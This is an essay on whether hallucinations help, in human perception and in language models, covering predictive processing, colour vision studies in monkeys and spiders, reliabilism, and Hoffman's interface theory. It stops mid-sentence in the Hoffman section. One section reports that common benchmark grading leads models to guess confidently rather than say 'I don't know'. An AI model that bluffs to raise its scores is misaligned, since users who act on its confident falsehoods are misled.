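# Whether hallucinations can be useful, in human perception and in language models

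## Hallucination, confabulation and the difference between use and trust

In medicine and philosophy, a hallucination is an experience that resembles perception but has no matching object or stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Engineers have borrowed the word for the false statements produced by language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In both uses, the word describes a fault. But the brain also adds a good deal that the senses did not supply to ordinary, successful perception, and researchers have found tasks on which a model's invented output improves the result. This raises the question of when constructed content helps, and the harder question of whether its usefulness is any reason to believe it.

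### Experiences, accounts and outputs

Soteriou, in *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception*, starts from a visual experience as of a red object. If the person really is seeing an object and its red colour, the perception is veridical, which means that it shows things as they are. If the object is in fact green, the experience is an illusion: a perception of a real object that gets some of its properties wrong. If the person is seeing no object at all, it is a hallucination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) is stricter and keeps "hallucination" for an experience that seems to the subject exactly like a veridical one. Philosophers need that version for their arguments. Clinical hallucinations often fall short of it, and some people know, while a vision lasts, that nothing is there. The looser sense covers both. (The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman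 uses the word in a sense of his own, which comes up with his simulated animals.)

Filling-in happens when the visual system completes a region from which it receives no signal. Everyone has such a region in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but nobody sees a hole there. Confabulation is an invented account that fills a gap in what a person remembers or knows, given without any intention to deceive. It occurs after certain kinds of brain damage and in some dementias, and patients are typically very sure of their stories, even when shown contrary evidence.

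OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as answers that a model generates confidently but that aren't true. A somewhat wider definition is more useful here: output presented as fact that is false, or that has no support in the model's input or in the world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), gives examples of both. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word in the question has only one. When the same model was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. An unsupported answer can also be true. A model that picked birthdays at random would be right about once in 365 tries, but it would have no more support for the correct date than for the wrong ones.

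Many critics object to saying that language models "hallucinate". Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that human hallucinations are conscious experiences, so the term implies that software can have experiences too. He prefers "confabulate", because confabulation is mainly something one does rather than experiences. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* describes it as "making stuff up without realising that one is doing so". Tshilidzi Marwala argues in the United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* that the metaphor makes a predictable engineering failure seem like a mysterious quirk and lets developers avoid responsibility. He would accept "model confabulation" or "data-driven fabrication".

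"Confabulation" is not obviously a better term, because people who confabulate are sincere, and sincerity is also a mental state. Some writers therefore reject both words. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater call the output bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to its truth. Emily Bender and Nanna Inie have proposed "undesirable output", which would rule out useful hallucinations by definition. Most of the literature has kept "hallucination", though "confabulation" fits best where a model's output fills a gap much as a patient's story does. Some researchers defend confabulation in models as valuable, an argument best judged alongside the human cases.

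### Perception as inference

Seth also applies the word "hallucination" to healthy perception. In his view, what people consciously perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, and the signals serve mainly to correct that guess. He calls this "controlled hallucination". The philosopher Andy Clark holds a similar view, and in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination* (2019) he suggests reversing the phrase and calling hallucination a kind of uncontrolled perception.

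The theory behind the slogan is called predictive processing. Thompson, in *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, explains it with an example from the philosopher Alva Noë. Someone wakes in the dark during a power cut and feels around for a torch, guided only by a mental map of the furniture. A stubbed toe shows that the map is wrong, so the person revises it, moves on, and tries not to be wrong again. According to the theory, the brain runs this cycle of prediction, error and revision all the time, even in daylight, without anyone noticing.

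How far should an error move the guess? Statistics has a standard answer. Call what the perceiver expects beforehand the prior, and suppose that both the prior and the signal are uncertain by a known amount, given as a variance. The precision of each is one divided by its variance. The best estimate is then the average of the two, each weighted by its precision:

estimate = (prior × prior precision + signal × signal precision) ÷ (prior precision + signal precision)

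Suppose a walker expects a post to be 10 metres away, with a variance of 1, and a hazy glimpse suggests 14 metres, with a variance of 4. Precision is the inverse of variance, so the precisions are 1 and 0.25. The combined estimate is (10 × 1 + 14 × 0.25) ÷ 1.25, or 10.8 metres. The glimpse moves the estimate a fifth of the way from 10 to 14 metres because it has a fifth of the total precision.

The best estimate to act on is 10.8 metres, although neither the memory nor the eye supplied that figure. If both uncertainties follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and are independent, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, against 1 for the prior alone and 4 for the look alone. This is the simplest sense in which a contribution from the perceiver can make perception more accurate. But if this post is actually at 14 metres, estimates made from single looks would average only 10.8. Using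 the prior improves accuracy on average across the posts it correctly describes, but reduces it for unusual ones.

The same rule gives Clark's reversal a definite meaning. In thick fog, the variance of the look might rise to 100, and the estimate would then be 10.04, almost the same as the prior. A system that wrongly gave its signals very low precision would behave as if it were always in fog and perceive what it expected.

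Thompson has two objections to Seth's phrase. First, if all of reality as we know it is a hallucination, then so is the neuroscience that is supposed to show this. Second, perceiving is something a whole animal does in relation to its surroundings, so locating it inside the brain is like thinking that flying happens inside a bird's wings. Neither objection affects the arithmetic. Thompson allows that predictive processing offers a framework for testable models of what the brain contributes to perception, but he objects to identifying experience with the contents of such a model. A simpler reason for caution about the phrase is that the walker's estimate is not a hallucination by the definitions above, because it is of a real post and is corrected by a real signal. It is at worst a slight illusion. Evidence that priors improve perception therefore does not yet show that hallucinations do.

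### Why language models produce falsehoods

Language models also fill gaps from expectation, and Kalai and colleagues give a statistical account of why the results are so often false. The account has one part for each of the two main stages of training.

In pretraining, a model fits its probabilities to a huge body of text. Suppose that text contained no errors at all. The model would still have to spread its probability over strings it has never seen, and some of those are false. To measure the effect, Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with an easier task: looking at a statement and classifying it as valid or erroneous. Any language model can serve as such a classifier, if one counts as valid every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Where that classifier fails, the model must be putting substantial probability on errors, and this yields a lower bound:

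error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives to a set of statements and their share of the training data. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays the middle term is also tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates. That leaves the misclassification rate, and a person's name doesn't help to classify a birthday as right or wrong.

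Some facts follow no pattern, so a learner can know them only by encountering them. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear just once in the training data, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The bound applies only to calibrated models that are meant to match the distribution of language. A program with a fixed table of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be a very limited language model.

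Later training could teach models to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame its failure to do so on how models are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error. If a model has probability p of being right, answering then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so a model that is less than 90% likely to be right scores better on average by abstaining.

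Some evaluations already penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics whose main score deducts points for false answers but not for refusals. In the late-2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, but it is a very small model and is very unlikely to have achieved this by knowing the answers. A low rate may therefore reflect a readiness to abstain as much as knowledge.

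Language models have no single hallucination rate. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six small open models on concepts that do not exist. The models invented a description 33.4% of the time when asked what such a concept meant, but were wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Rates ranged from 7.3% to 73.3% across the models. A developer's own published figure can also change. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch page for its Astra model first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, about three hours later, 2%. The figure for the previous model fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI described the changes as fixes.

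### Truth, help and grounds for belief

Whether a piece of constructed content is true, whether it helps, and whether its helping is a reason to believe it are three separate questions. Suppose someone is sure that their keys are in the kitchen, gets up to look, and finds them in the hall on the way. The belief was false but it helped, and finding the keys does nothing to support it. If they had believed the keys were in the left-hand drawer and found them there, the success would have confirmed the belief.

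The difference is whether the help depended on the content being true. A success supports a claim to the extent that the success was more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If the success was equally likely either way, it does not change the odds that the claim is true. Using an output means gaining something from it without having to believe it, while trusting it means believing it, or acting on it, without a separate check.

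Trust requires reliability, measured by how often a process gives true results in the conditions where people use it. A process that is usually right may not be reliable enough. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures how many easy questions models get right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. Someone who asks a question once and acts on the reply cannot tell from that reply whether it is one of the failures.

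Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 5% of the days when she forecasts a 5% chance of rain, on about 70% of the days when she forecasts 70%, and so on. A source whose proposals are nearly all false can be perfectly calibrated if it gives each one the right low probability, and its user then knows what to expect. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a test in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, Vempala (2025) blames later training that scores "I don't know" no better than an error.

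Reliabilism is the view that whether a belief is justified depends on reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) identifies the turning point as a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman, who proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, such as perception or good reasoning, rather than wishful thinking or guesswork. The process must produce true beliefs well over half the time, though the exact threshold is vague. Two imaginary cases challenge the theory. In the first, Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, and one day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Most people judge that his belief is not justified, although the process is reliable. In the second, a demon gives people experiences just like ours in a world where they are all false. Their beliefs seem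 as justified as ours, although the process is hopelessly unreliable. Reliabilists have replies to both cases. Norman's case carries a practical warning that a good track record is of little help to someone who has no access to it. The demon case shows that a process's reliability depends on its surroundings. The theory does not consider whether a belief is beneficial, so a process that mostly produces helpful falsehoods justifies none of them.

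Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks that this concern with truth leaves out much of science. In *True Enough* (2017), she argues that science openly relies on models known to be false, and that these models are part of the understanding it provides. No real gas fits the ideal gas model exactly. Biologists treat populations as infinite to remove the effects of chance and see what selection alone would do. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin adds the example of a dripping tap. Near the point where a drop breaks off, physicists treat the water as a line and ignore gravity, which shows why quite different liquids break with the same shape, a pattern that a complete description would obscure. She calls such devices felicitous falsehoods, and holds that one may accept them as part of a theory that is acceptable as a whole. A reply, *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*,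 offers a more modest reading, in which the falsehoods have only instrumental value, as means to understanding. On either reading, Elgin's examples differ from a typical hallucination in what the user knows. The biologist knows that the population is finite and roughly which conclusions the assumption would make unreliable, while a lawyer who relies on an invented court case doesn't know that it is invented or which conclusions it affects.

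### A source that is right one time in twenty

Imagine a source of proposals, which could be a person, a model or a table of random numbers, that is right 5% of the time. Acting on a true proposal brings in 100. Acting on a false one costs 50. Someone who acts on every proposal untested can expect, on average,

0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 50 = 5 − 47.5 = −42.5

for each. Now add a decisive test, meaning a check, independent of the source, that reliably separates the good proposals from the bad. Let it cost 1 and, for simplicity, never err. The user pays for the test every time and acts only on what passes:

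0.05 × 100 − 1 = +4

The source is useful but untrustworthy. When a proposal passes, the test gives the user good reason to believe it. But the source is no more reliable than before, and its next proposal still has only a 5% chance of being right.

Without a test, acting on the source's proposals is profitable only if the source is right more than one time in three. With the test, more than one time in a hundred is enough. The source's accuracy still matters, because a generator of random proposals might be right once in a million tries, and testing its output would keep losing money.

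These numbers also complicate the case for teaching models to abstain. A loss of 50 against a gain of 100 corresponds to a confidence target of one third in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, so a model that follows the rule would answer "I don't know" when it is 5% confident. That is the right answer for a user who cannot check, but a user with an easy, decisive test loses 4 per question as a result.

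Much depends on how decisive the test is. Suppose it still passes every true proposal but also passes one in ten false proposals, which many people would consider a decent filter. The average becomes 5 − 4.75 − 1, or −0.75, so the arrangement loses money. Because false proposals are so much more common than true ones, about two thirds of those that pass are still false.

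## Colour vision: finding and identifying things by hues they may not have

Ripe strawberries look red, and people use that colour to find them. Some philosophers think no strawberry is red in the way it looks. If they are right, everyone with normal colour vision has a lifelong and very useful illusion. It would not be a hallucination, because the strawberry is there and only its colour is in doubt. Physics and physiology do not settle whether these philosophers are right, but they show how much of a colour comes from the eye and brain.

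### From cones to hues

Colour vision begins with receptors called cones, and each type of cone is more sensitive to some wavelengths of light than to others. Wilkins and Osorio, in *Object colours, material properties and animal signals*, give the response of a cone to a surface as

q = ∫ s(λ) l(λ) r(λ) dλ

where, at each wavelength λ, s is the cone's sensitivity, l is the intensity of the light falling on the surface, and r is the proportion of it that the surface reflects. One multiplies the three at every visible wavelength and adds up the results. A whole spectrum goes in and a single number comes out. If a cone is twice as sensitive to orange light as to green, one unit of orange light and two units of green produce the same response. For this reason, as Skorupski and Chittka explain in *Is colour cognitive?* (2009), an eye with only one type of cone is colour-blind. A stronger response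 could mean a different wavelength or just a brighter light.

Two types of cone respond to most wavelengths in different proportions, so cells further along the visual pathway can recover some of the lost information by comparing the two responses. Vision scientists call this opponent processing. Measurements in *The effect of colour vision status on the detection and selection of fruits by tamarins* (Smith and colleagues, 2003) show why it helps. The researchers recorded the light reflected by the fruit and leaves of *Abuta fluminum*, a plant whose fruit wild tamarins (small South American monkeys) eat in Peru, and calculated how strongly the light from each would excite a tamarin's cones. On a scale where a white standard scores 1, ripe fruit scored 0.202 for the long-wave cone and 0.167 for the middle-wave cone. Leaves scored about 0.048 for both.

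In even light, the fruit is nearly four times as bright as the leaves, but forest light is patchy. If shade cuts the light on the fruit to a quarter, its two scores add up to 0.092, against 0.097 for a leaf in full light, and the two can no longer be told apart by brightness. As long as the shade dims all wavelengths equally, the long-wave cone's share of the total stays at 0.55 for the fruit and 0.50 for the leaf.

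Most people have three types of cone. A "red-green" channel compares the long-wave and middle-wave cones, a "blue-yellow" channel compares the short-wave cones with the other two, and a luminance channel carries brightness. The hues people experience have a similar structure. Some shades look purely red, yellow, green or blue, and the rest look like blends, as orange looks both reddish and yellowish. No ordinary shade looks both reddish and greenish. However, the channel names are only approximate, and nobody has fully explained how the channels' signals produce the hues people see.

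Comparing cones does not bring back everything. Imagine an eye with two receptor types, A and B, in light that has just three bands, short, middle and long, each with an intensity of 1. Receptor A has sensitivities of 1, 2 and 1 to the three bands, and B has sensitivities of 0, 1 and 2. One surface reflects 20%, 60% and 30% of the bands, and another reflects 50%, 40% and 40%. The responses are:

first surface: A = 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.7; B = 0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

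second surface: A = 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.7; B = 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2

The surfaces are quite different, but this eye cannot tell them apart, and no later processing can recover the difference. Such pairs are called metamers. A third receptor with sensitivities of 2, 1 and 0 would separate them, because it would respond 1.0 to the first surface and 1.4 to the second. A change of lighting, such as halving the short-wave light, would also separate them, because receptor A would then respond 1.6 to the first surface and 1.45 to the second. Human eyes reduce a much richer spectrum to three numbers, so people have metamers too.

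### Hardin's two jobs for colour

The philosopher C. L. Hardin argued in *The Virtues of Illusion* (1992) that hues are useful for both finding and identifying things, even if nothing in surfaces corresponds to them. An animal needs to respond to small differences in wavelength to pick out an object from surroundings of about the same lightness. But to recognise the object again, or to read a signal from another animal, it needs a few broad, memorable categories that ignore small differences. If it treated every shade as a separate kind of thing, it would have to learn about each one separately.

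Hardin thought that colour helps only a little in finding things but much more in identifying them. In his account, the same neural machinery does both, by reducing wavelength information to combinations of four basic hues. This gives a brain of limited capacity a quick way to store and use what the eye takes in. Skorupski and Chittka illustrate identification with pictures of a London bus, a postbox and a phone box. The three have no obvious feature in common in black and white, but in colour they clearly go together.

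None of this requires the world to contain four matching kinds of surface. An office can file its papers under red, yellow, green and blue tabs, and the system will work as long as the staff use the tabs consistently, whether or not the papers are coloured.

The argument shows that hues *need not* match anything in surfaces. It leaves open whether they do, so someone who thinks that redness is a property of strawberries could accept almost all of it. Eliminativism, the view that objects have no colours, needs further support. Experiments can also test Hardin's claim that colour helps animals find and recognise things.

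### Monkeys with two and three types of cone

Most monkeys of Central and South America come close to providing an ideal comparison, between animals that differ in colour vision and little else. Hiramatsu, Melin and colleagues (2008) explain in *Importance of Achromatic Contrast in Short-Range Fruit Foraging of Primates* that these monkeys have one gene, on the X chromosome, for their middle-wave or long-wave receptor, and that the gene comes in different versions. A male has a single X chromosome, so he has only one version alongside his short-wave cones, which makes him a dichromat, with no red-green channel. A female who inherits two different versions is a trichromat, with three types of cone. Dichromats and trichromats live in the same group and eat from the same trees.

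In captivity, trichromats are better than dichromats at finding ripe fruit. Smith and colleagues gave 16 tamarins, six of them trichromats, a panel of 21 artificial fruits among paper leaves in dappled light. Seven fruits had the colour of ripe *Abuta* and contained half a gram of fudge, seven had a half-ripe colour and contained a quarter of a gram, and seven had the unripe colour and were empty. Trichromats needed an average of 1.8 training trials to learn the task, and dichromats needed 4.6. Among their first six fruits, trichromats took an average of 3.06 ripe ones and dichromats took 2.13. Picking at random would yield 2, so the dichromats were hardly using the colours.

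Field studies are less clear. Hiramatsu and colleagues watched 21 spider monkeys in Costa Rica (12 dichromats and 9 trichromats) make 5,517 attempts to choose fruit within arm's reach. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they tried fruits, how readily they accepted them or how fast they fed. The contrast in brightness between fruit and leaf predicted success. At close range the reddish figs were also darker than the leaves behind them, so a monkey without a red-green channel could still use brightness to find them. The colour measurements suggest that trichromacy would help more at a distance, where the leaves in view vary widely in brightness but little along the red-green dimension.

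Bunce (2011) looked for such an advantage in titi monkeys searching for small, short-lived food patches, which they were unlikely to remember. Females found these patches more often than their dichromatic mates. This was true even of dichromatic females, so having three types of cone cannot fully explain the difference. Bunce detected no difference between trichromatic and dichromatic females, but thought a larger sample might reveal one.

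A much larger sample did show an advantage for trichromatic capuchins. *Trichromacy increases fruit intake rates of wild capuchins* (Melin and colleagues, 2017) analysed 19,043 feeding events by 72 monkeys over 14 months. After allowing for the plant species and the monkey's age, it found that trichromats ate conspicuously coloured fruit faster than dichromats did. In the same species, *Trichromatic perception of flower colour improves resource detection among New World monkeys* (Hogan, Fedigan and colleagues, 2018) found that trichromats made more use of small patches of flowers.

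Dichromats are better than trichromats at catching camouflaged insects in low light, and they can compensate for what they don't see. According to the review *Color vision diversity and significance in primates*, dichromatic capuchins sniff more figs before eating, especially figs that are hard to spot, and feed at the same rate as trichromats. DePasquale, Hogan and colleagues (2023) found in *Does colour vision type drive dietary and nutritional niche differentiation* that the two kinds of capuchin ate different invertebrates but had similar nutrition overall.

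*The Heterozygote Superiority Hypothesis for Polymorphic Color Vision Is Not Supported by Long-Term Fitness Data* reports that trichromatic females had no advantage in fertility, in their own survival or in the survival of their offspring, based on 26 years of records of wild capuchins. An 18-year study of spider monkeys also found no effect of trichromacy on reproduction. If seeing red were a large advantage, one would expect trichromats to leave more descendants. A red-green channel helps with certain foods under certain conditions, but other abilities seem to make up for its absence in the long run.

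Monkeys with different cones might differ in other ways too. Powell, Stalcup and Taylor (2026), in *Color vision improves foraging success and accelerates reproduction in a jumping spider*, avoided this problem by varying the prey rather than the animals' eyes. They trained 49 female spiders with painted termites. Red termites tasted bitter and grey ones did not. Both colours came in three brightness levels, so only redness reliably marked bitter prey. After four weeks, 34 spiders attacked a grey termite first and 15 attacked a red one. In the next stage, red still marked bitter prey for half of the spiders, while the rest got only grey termites, some of them bitter.

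The spiders that could use colour were less likely to begin with a bitter termite, and they ate more of the non-bitter ones. Over 60 days they also laid their first eggs sooner, although they did not produce more eggs or young. This is good evidence that colour itself helped them. But the experimenters made red a perfect predictor of bitterness, and the result does not show how often colour is such a reliable guide in wild prey.

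These findings do not establish Hardin's claim, because they all concern the use of wavelength information, which an animal or device can use without seeing hues. Skorupski and Chittka mention machines that sort fruit by its spectrum and presumably experience nothing. Moreover, a dichromatic monkey may well see hues, only fewer of them. To find out what the experience of hue adds, researchers would ideally study someone whose cones work but who sees no colours.

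### Seeing coloured edges without colours

In 1970 a 22-year-old man, whom researchers call MS, suffered brain damage, probably from viral encephalitis. It left him with cerebral achromatopsia, a loss of colour experience caused by damage to the brain rather than the eyes. People with the complete form describe their surroundings as drab and grey. Yet according to Will Davies's *The Paradox of Colour Constancy*, all three of MS's cone types work, and tests of his sensitivity to different wavelengths suggest that his opponent processing also survives.

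In *Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour* (2019), Chadwick, Heywood and colleagues asked MS, then 67, to arrange coloured chips of equal brightness in order of hue. His error score was 1,268. A person his age with normal vision would score 170 to 195, and someone placing the chips at random would score about 1,200.

MS, who has cerebral achromatopsia, can still consciously and effortlessly see a shape that differs from its background only in colour, although he cannot tell the two colours apart. He can also see movement in a pattern defined by colour alone. *Chromatic edges, surfaces and constancies in cerebral achromatopsia* (Kentridge, Heywood and Cowey) reports that he could even distinguish borders made from different pairs of equally bright colours, but not when the borders were masked. *Pupillary responses to coloured and contourless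 displays in total cerebral achromatopsia* (Cowey, Alexander and colleagues, 2008) reports that coloured figures that faded gradually into the background were often completely invisible to achromatopsic patients, despite a strong difference in colour. The surviving processes seem to use wavelength mainly to find sharp edges.

People can therefore still do the first of Hardin's jobs, separating an object from its surroundings, to a useful extent without any experience of hue. They are much worse at the second, identifying the object. The 2025 review *Assessing higher-order visual functions* lists telling apart banknotes, stamps and traffic signals among the everyday tasks that the condition can disrupt. These tasks require people to recognise something by its colour, often with no other colour beside it for comparison.

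MS's case does not isolate what hue contributes, however, because his brain damage was extensive and he also has trouble recognising faces and objects. When Chadwick and colleagues asked him to rank photographs of glasses of tea by strength, his answers were consistent but mostly reversed. He averaged −0.53 on a scale where +1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is chance and −1 is a perfect reversal. People with normal vision who saw the pictures in greyscale averaged between 0.90 and 0.97, about as good as those who saw them in colour. Colour made more difference when they ranked the tea by milkiness, with averages from 0.77 to 0.89 in greyscale and from 0.96 to 1 in colour. Seeing the pictures without colour was evidently a much smaller handicap than MS's injuries.

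Another kind of brain damage leaves more of colour vision intact. People with optic aphasia for colours, which Davies (2018) discusses in *Colour vision and seeing colours*, can still see the differences between shades but have great difficulty sorting them into categories such as red and green. This fits Hardin's division of labour and suggests that categorising needs some mechanism that telling shades apart does not, even if the two share the earlier stages.

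### Who sees pure green?

People with normal colour vision disagree about which green looks neither yellowish nor bluish. In the same light, a paint chip that looks pure green to one person looks slightly bluish to another. Cohen, in *A Relationalist's Guide to Error About Color Perception*, stresses that the disagreement is not due to defective eyes, because these people pass the standard tests. The question is which of them sees the chip's real colour.

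Alex Byrne and David Hilbert are physicalists about colour. They identify each colour with a type of surface reflectance, which the chip has whether or not anyone is looking. Metamers are no great problem for them, since different spectra can belong to one type. They compare colour vision to a thermostat, which has to be set correctly to detect that a room is below 65°F, even though the temperature does not depend on thermostats. Likewise, colours need a perceiver to be seen but not to exist. On this view, at most one of the two observers is right about the chip, and perhaps nobody can ever know which.

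Cohen finds that reply coherent but "pretty desperate". He says centuries of effort have produced no good reason to prefer one normal observer to another, and any reason for preferring one would be matched by an equally good reason for preferring the other. As a relationalist, he holds that colours are relations between objects, perceivers and viewing conditions. On this view, the chip is pure green for the first observer in this light and not pure green for the second, so both are right.

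A theory on which everyone is right still has to allow for mistakes, and Cohen's does so in several ways. A drunk who sees a pink elephant is wrong because there is no elephant. When people call a real object red, they usually mean that it is red for perceivers much like themselves in roughly the usual conditions, so someone who calls a white wall red without realising that the lamp is red is mistaken.

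Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Outside Color* (2015), places colours in perceptual interactions between a perceiver, an object and the light between them. She would see no need to decide which observer is right about the chip's colour. Gatzia's *Reliable color misrepresentation and color vision* describes her unusual account of misperception. In very dim light, for example, colour vision becomes worse at its usual jobs, such as helping people recognise objects and tell shadows from surfaces. Chirimuuta counts this as real misperception, but she does not explain it as attributing the wrong colour to an object. If misperceiving a colour means that colour vision is serving the perceiver badly, a useful misperception of colour is almost a contradiction in terms.

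Eliminativists such as Hardin answer that neither observer is right, because the chip has no colour, only the power to make people see colours. Brown defends this answer in *Colour variation without objective colour* (2022). He agrees with relationalists that there is no good reason to favour one observer, but questions their verdict that both are right. He argues that relationalists count an experience of blue as veridical just because the object caused it, a test that nearly any experience of a real object would pass. Eliminativists accept that blueberries cause experiences of blue, and deny only that this makes blueberries blue.

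Brown's objection seems fair. If colour experience can hardly ever be wrong, we learn little about the blueberry from its being right. But an experience that could hardly have been wrong is still right, and the objection gives physicalists no reason to abandon their view. The disagreement over green does not refute physicalism either, because there can be facts that no one is able to discover. It does mean that physicalists must themselves accept some useful error, since on their view at least one of the two observers slightly misperceives the chip and will go on misperceiving others like it, without apparent harm.

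On all three rival theories, however, a person who sees a ripe strawberry as red in daylight is usually seeing it correctly, so ordinary colour experience is a useful illusion only if eliminativism is true. Its usefulness cannot show which theory is true, because colour experience helps people spot ripe fruit, follow a moving object and group things together on all of these theories. Brown calls such benefits theoretically neutral for that reason.

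### Error that is the same every time

If eliminativism is true, colour experiences are always false, but they are still a good guide. Angela Mendelovici, a philosopher of mind, calls this reliable misrepresentation. Gatzia explains it with a distinction from statistics. A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it keeps giving the same result for the same thing. A bathroom scale that always adds five kilograms is reliable but not valid, and its owner can still use it to find out whether she has lost weight. Similarly, if nothing is red, experiences of red are false in the same way every time, so people can still use them to find ripe strawberries.

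"Reliable" here means consistent. Reliabilists instead judge a process's reliability by how often it produces true beliefs. By that standard, a process that always leads people to attribute redness to things that lack it is completely unreliable.

Mendelovici wanted to challenge tracking theories, which hold that a mental state represents whatever it tracks when all goes well. Depending on the version, "going well" means either helping the creature to survive or flourish, or operating in the kind of conditions for which the state evolved. In both versions, a state that occurs when all goes well cannot be false, so the theories rule out reliable misrepresentation in advance. Mendelovici thinks that a general theory of the mind should not settle whether strawberries are red. She claimed only that colour might turn out to be a case of reliable misrepresentation.

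Gatzia goes further and argues that it is one. Part of her case is that the function of colour vision is not to detect colours. She cites a list by Chirimuuta of what colour contributes to vision, which includes finding contours, judging depth and recognising shadows. The list makes it implausible that colour vision exists just to report the colours of surfaces. But a thing can have many functions, and a system that helps with shadows and depth might report on surfaces as well. (Whether natural selection would favour perceptions that are useful but untrue is also a question for computer simulations.)

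The idea is convincing at least as an explanation of how false experience could guide action. To pick ripe strawberries, people only need them to look consistently different from unripe ones. If everything that now looks red had always looked blue, and vice versa, people would have learned to pick the strawberries that looked blue and would have eaten just as well.

### What a red fruit gives one reason to believe

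Someone who regularly reaches for red fruit among green leaves, and nearly always gets one, has good evidence that the fruit and the leaves reflect light differently. Otherwise she could not pick out the fruit by colour. But she would do equally well whether the redness she sees is in the fruit, is a relation between the fruit and herself, or is nowhere outside her mind. Her success therefore gives her no reason to prefer any of these theories.

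Judging from a fruit's colour that it is ripe is a further inference, and whether it holds depends on the forest. Hiramatsu and colleagues studied spider monkeys in one forest. Of the eight fruits the monkeys ate most, three turned reddish as they ripened, one turned purple, three stayed green and one stayed brown. A reddish fig there is probably ready to eat, but a green fruit might be too.

Even the belief that two things differ in colour can be wrong. The light reaching the eye depends on both the surface and the illumination, so two identical leaves can look different if one is in the yellow light of a low sun. People are fairly good at allowing for the illumination, an ability known as colour constancy, but it sometimes fails. The same patch can also appear to change colour when its background changes. If two surfaces look different side by side, in the same light and against the same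 background, one can be fairly confident that they reflect light differently.

Looking the same is weaker evidence, because of metamers. Wilkins and Osorio show that vivid colours, among which they include black and white, can come from fewer reflectance spectra than dull ones. Only one spectrum is perfectly white, while many produce the same mid-grey. Two matching vivid reds are therefore more likely to be physically alike than two matching greyish browns. Anyone who wants to check can compare the samples in both lamplight and daylight. In the earlier example, the surfaces that matched exactly stopped matching when the short-wave light fell by half.

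## Simulated animals whose perceptions track payoff instead of truth

Hardin argued that hues can be useful even if nothing in surfaces matches them. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, makes a similar claim about nearly everything people perceive. In *The Construction of Visual Reality*, he counts shapes, objects, space and time among the useful constructions. He bases his claim partly on computer simulations of evolution. Other researchers have since repeated these simulations with different assumptions and got very different results.

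### Icons on a desktop

Vision scientists often assume that natural selection favours accurate perception, because animals that see the world more as it is should live longer and leave more young. Hoffman objects that truth differs from benefit, and that only benefit affects how many young an animal leaves. A depth of 5,000 feet below sea level suits a deep-sea fish but kills a person, so the benefit of a state of the world depends on the animal as well as the state.

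Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop and calls his view the interface theory of perception. The icon for a file may be orange, rectangular and in the middle of the screen, but the file itself is none of these. The icon helps partly because it hides the voltages and magnetic fields that the user would otherwise have to deal with.

Hoffman argues that we should take our perceptions seriously, and so avoid stepping in front of a bus, without taking them literally. He compares them to icons on a computer desktop. Dragging an icon to the trash can destroy hours of work, even though the icon looks nothing like the file. He doesn't think people see the bus as it really is just because everyone at the kerb sees the same one, since they may all share the same kind of desktop.

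The comparison shows that an interface can be useful without resembling what lies behind it, but not that perception is such an interface. Hoffman relies on evolution to support that claim.

### When is the truth worth its price?

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (2010), Mark, Marion and Hoffman made simulated animals with different kinds of perception compete. In the simplest game, two animals choose among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. One animal sees the exact amounts. The other sees a territory as green if its food is above a threshold and as red otherwise, and picks a green one at random if there is one. Seeing exact amounts takes longer, so the two-colour animal chooses first. It also takes more energy, so the researchers subtracted energy from each animal according to the information it used, which was 3 bits for the two-colour animal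 and about 20 for the other.

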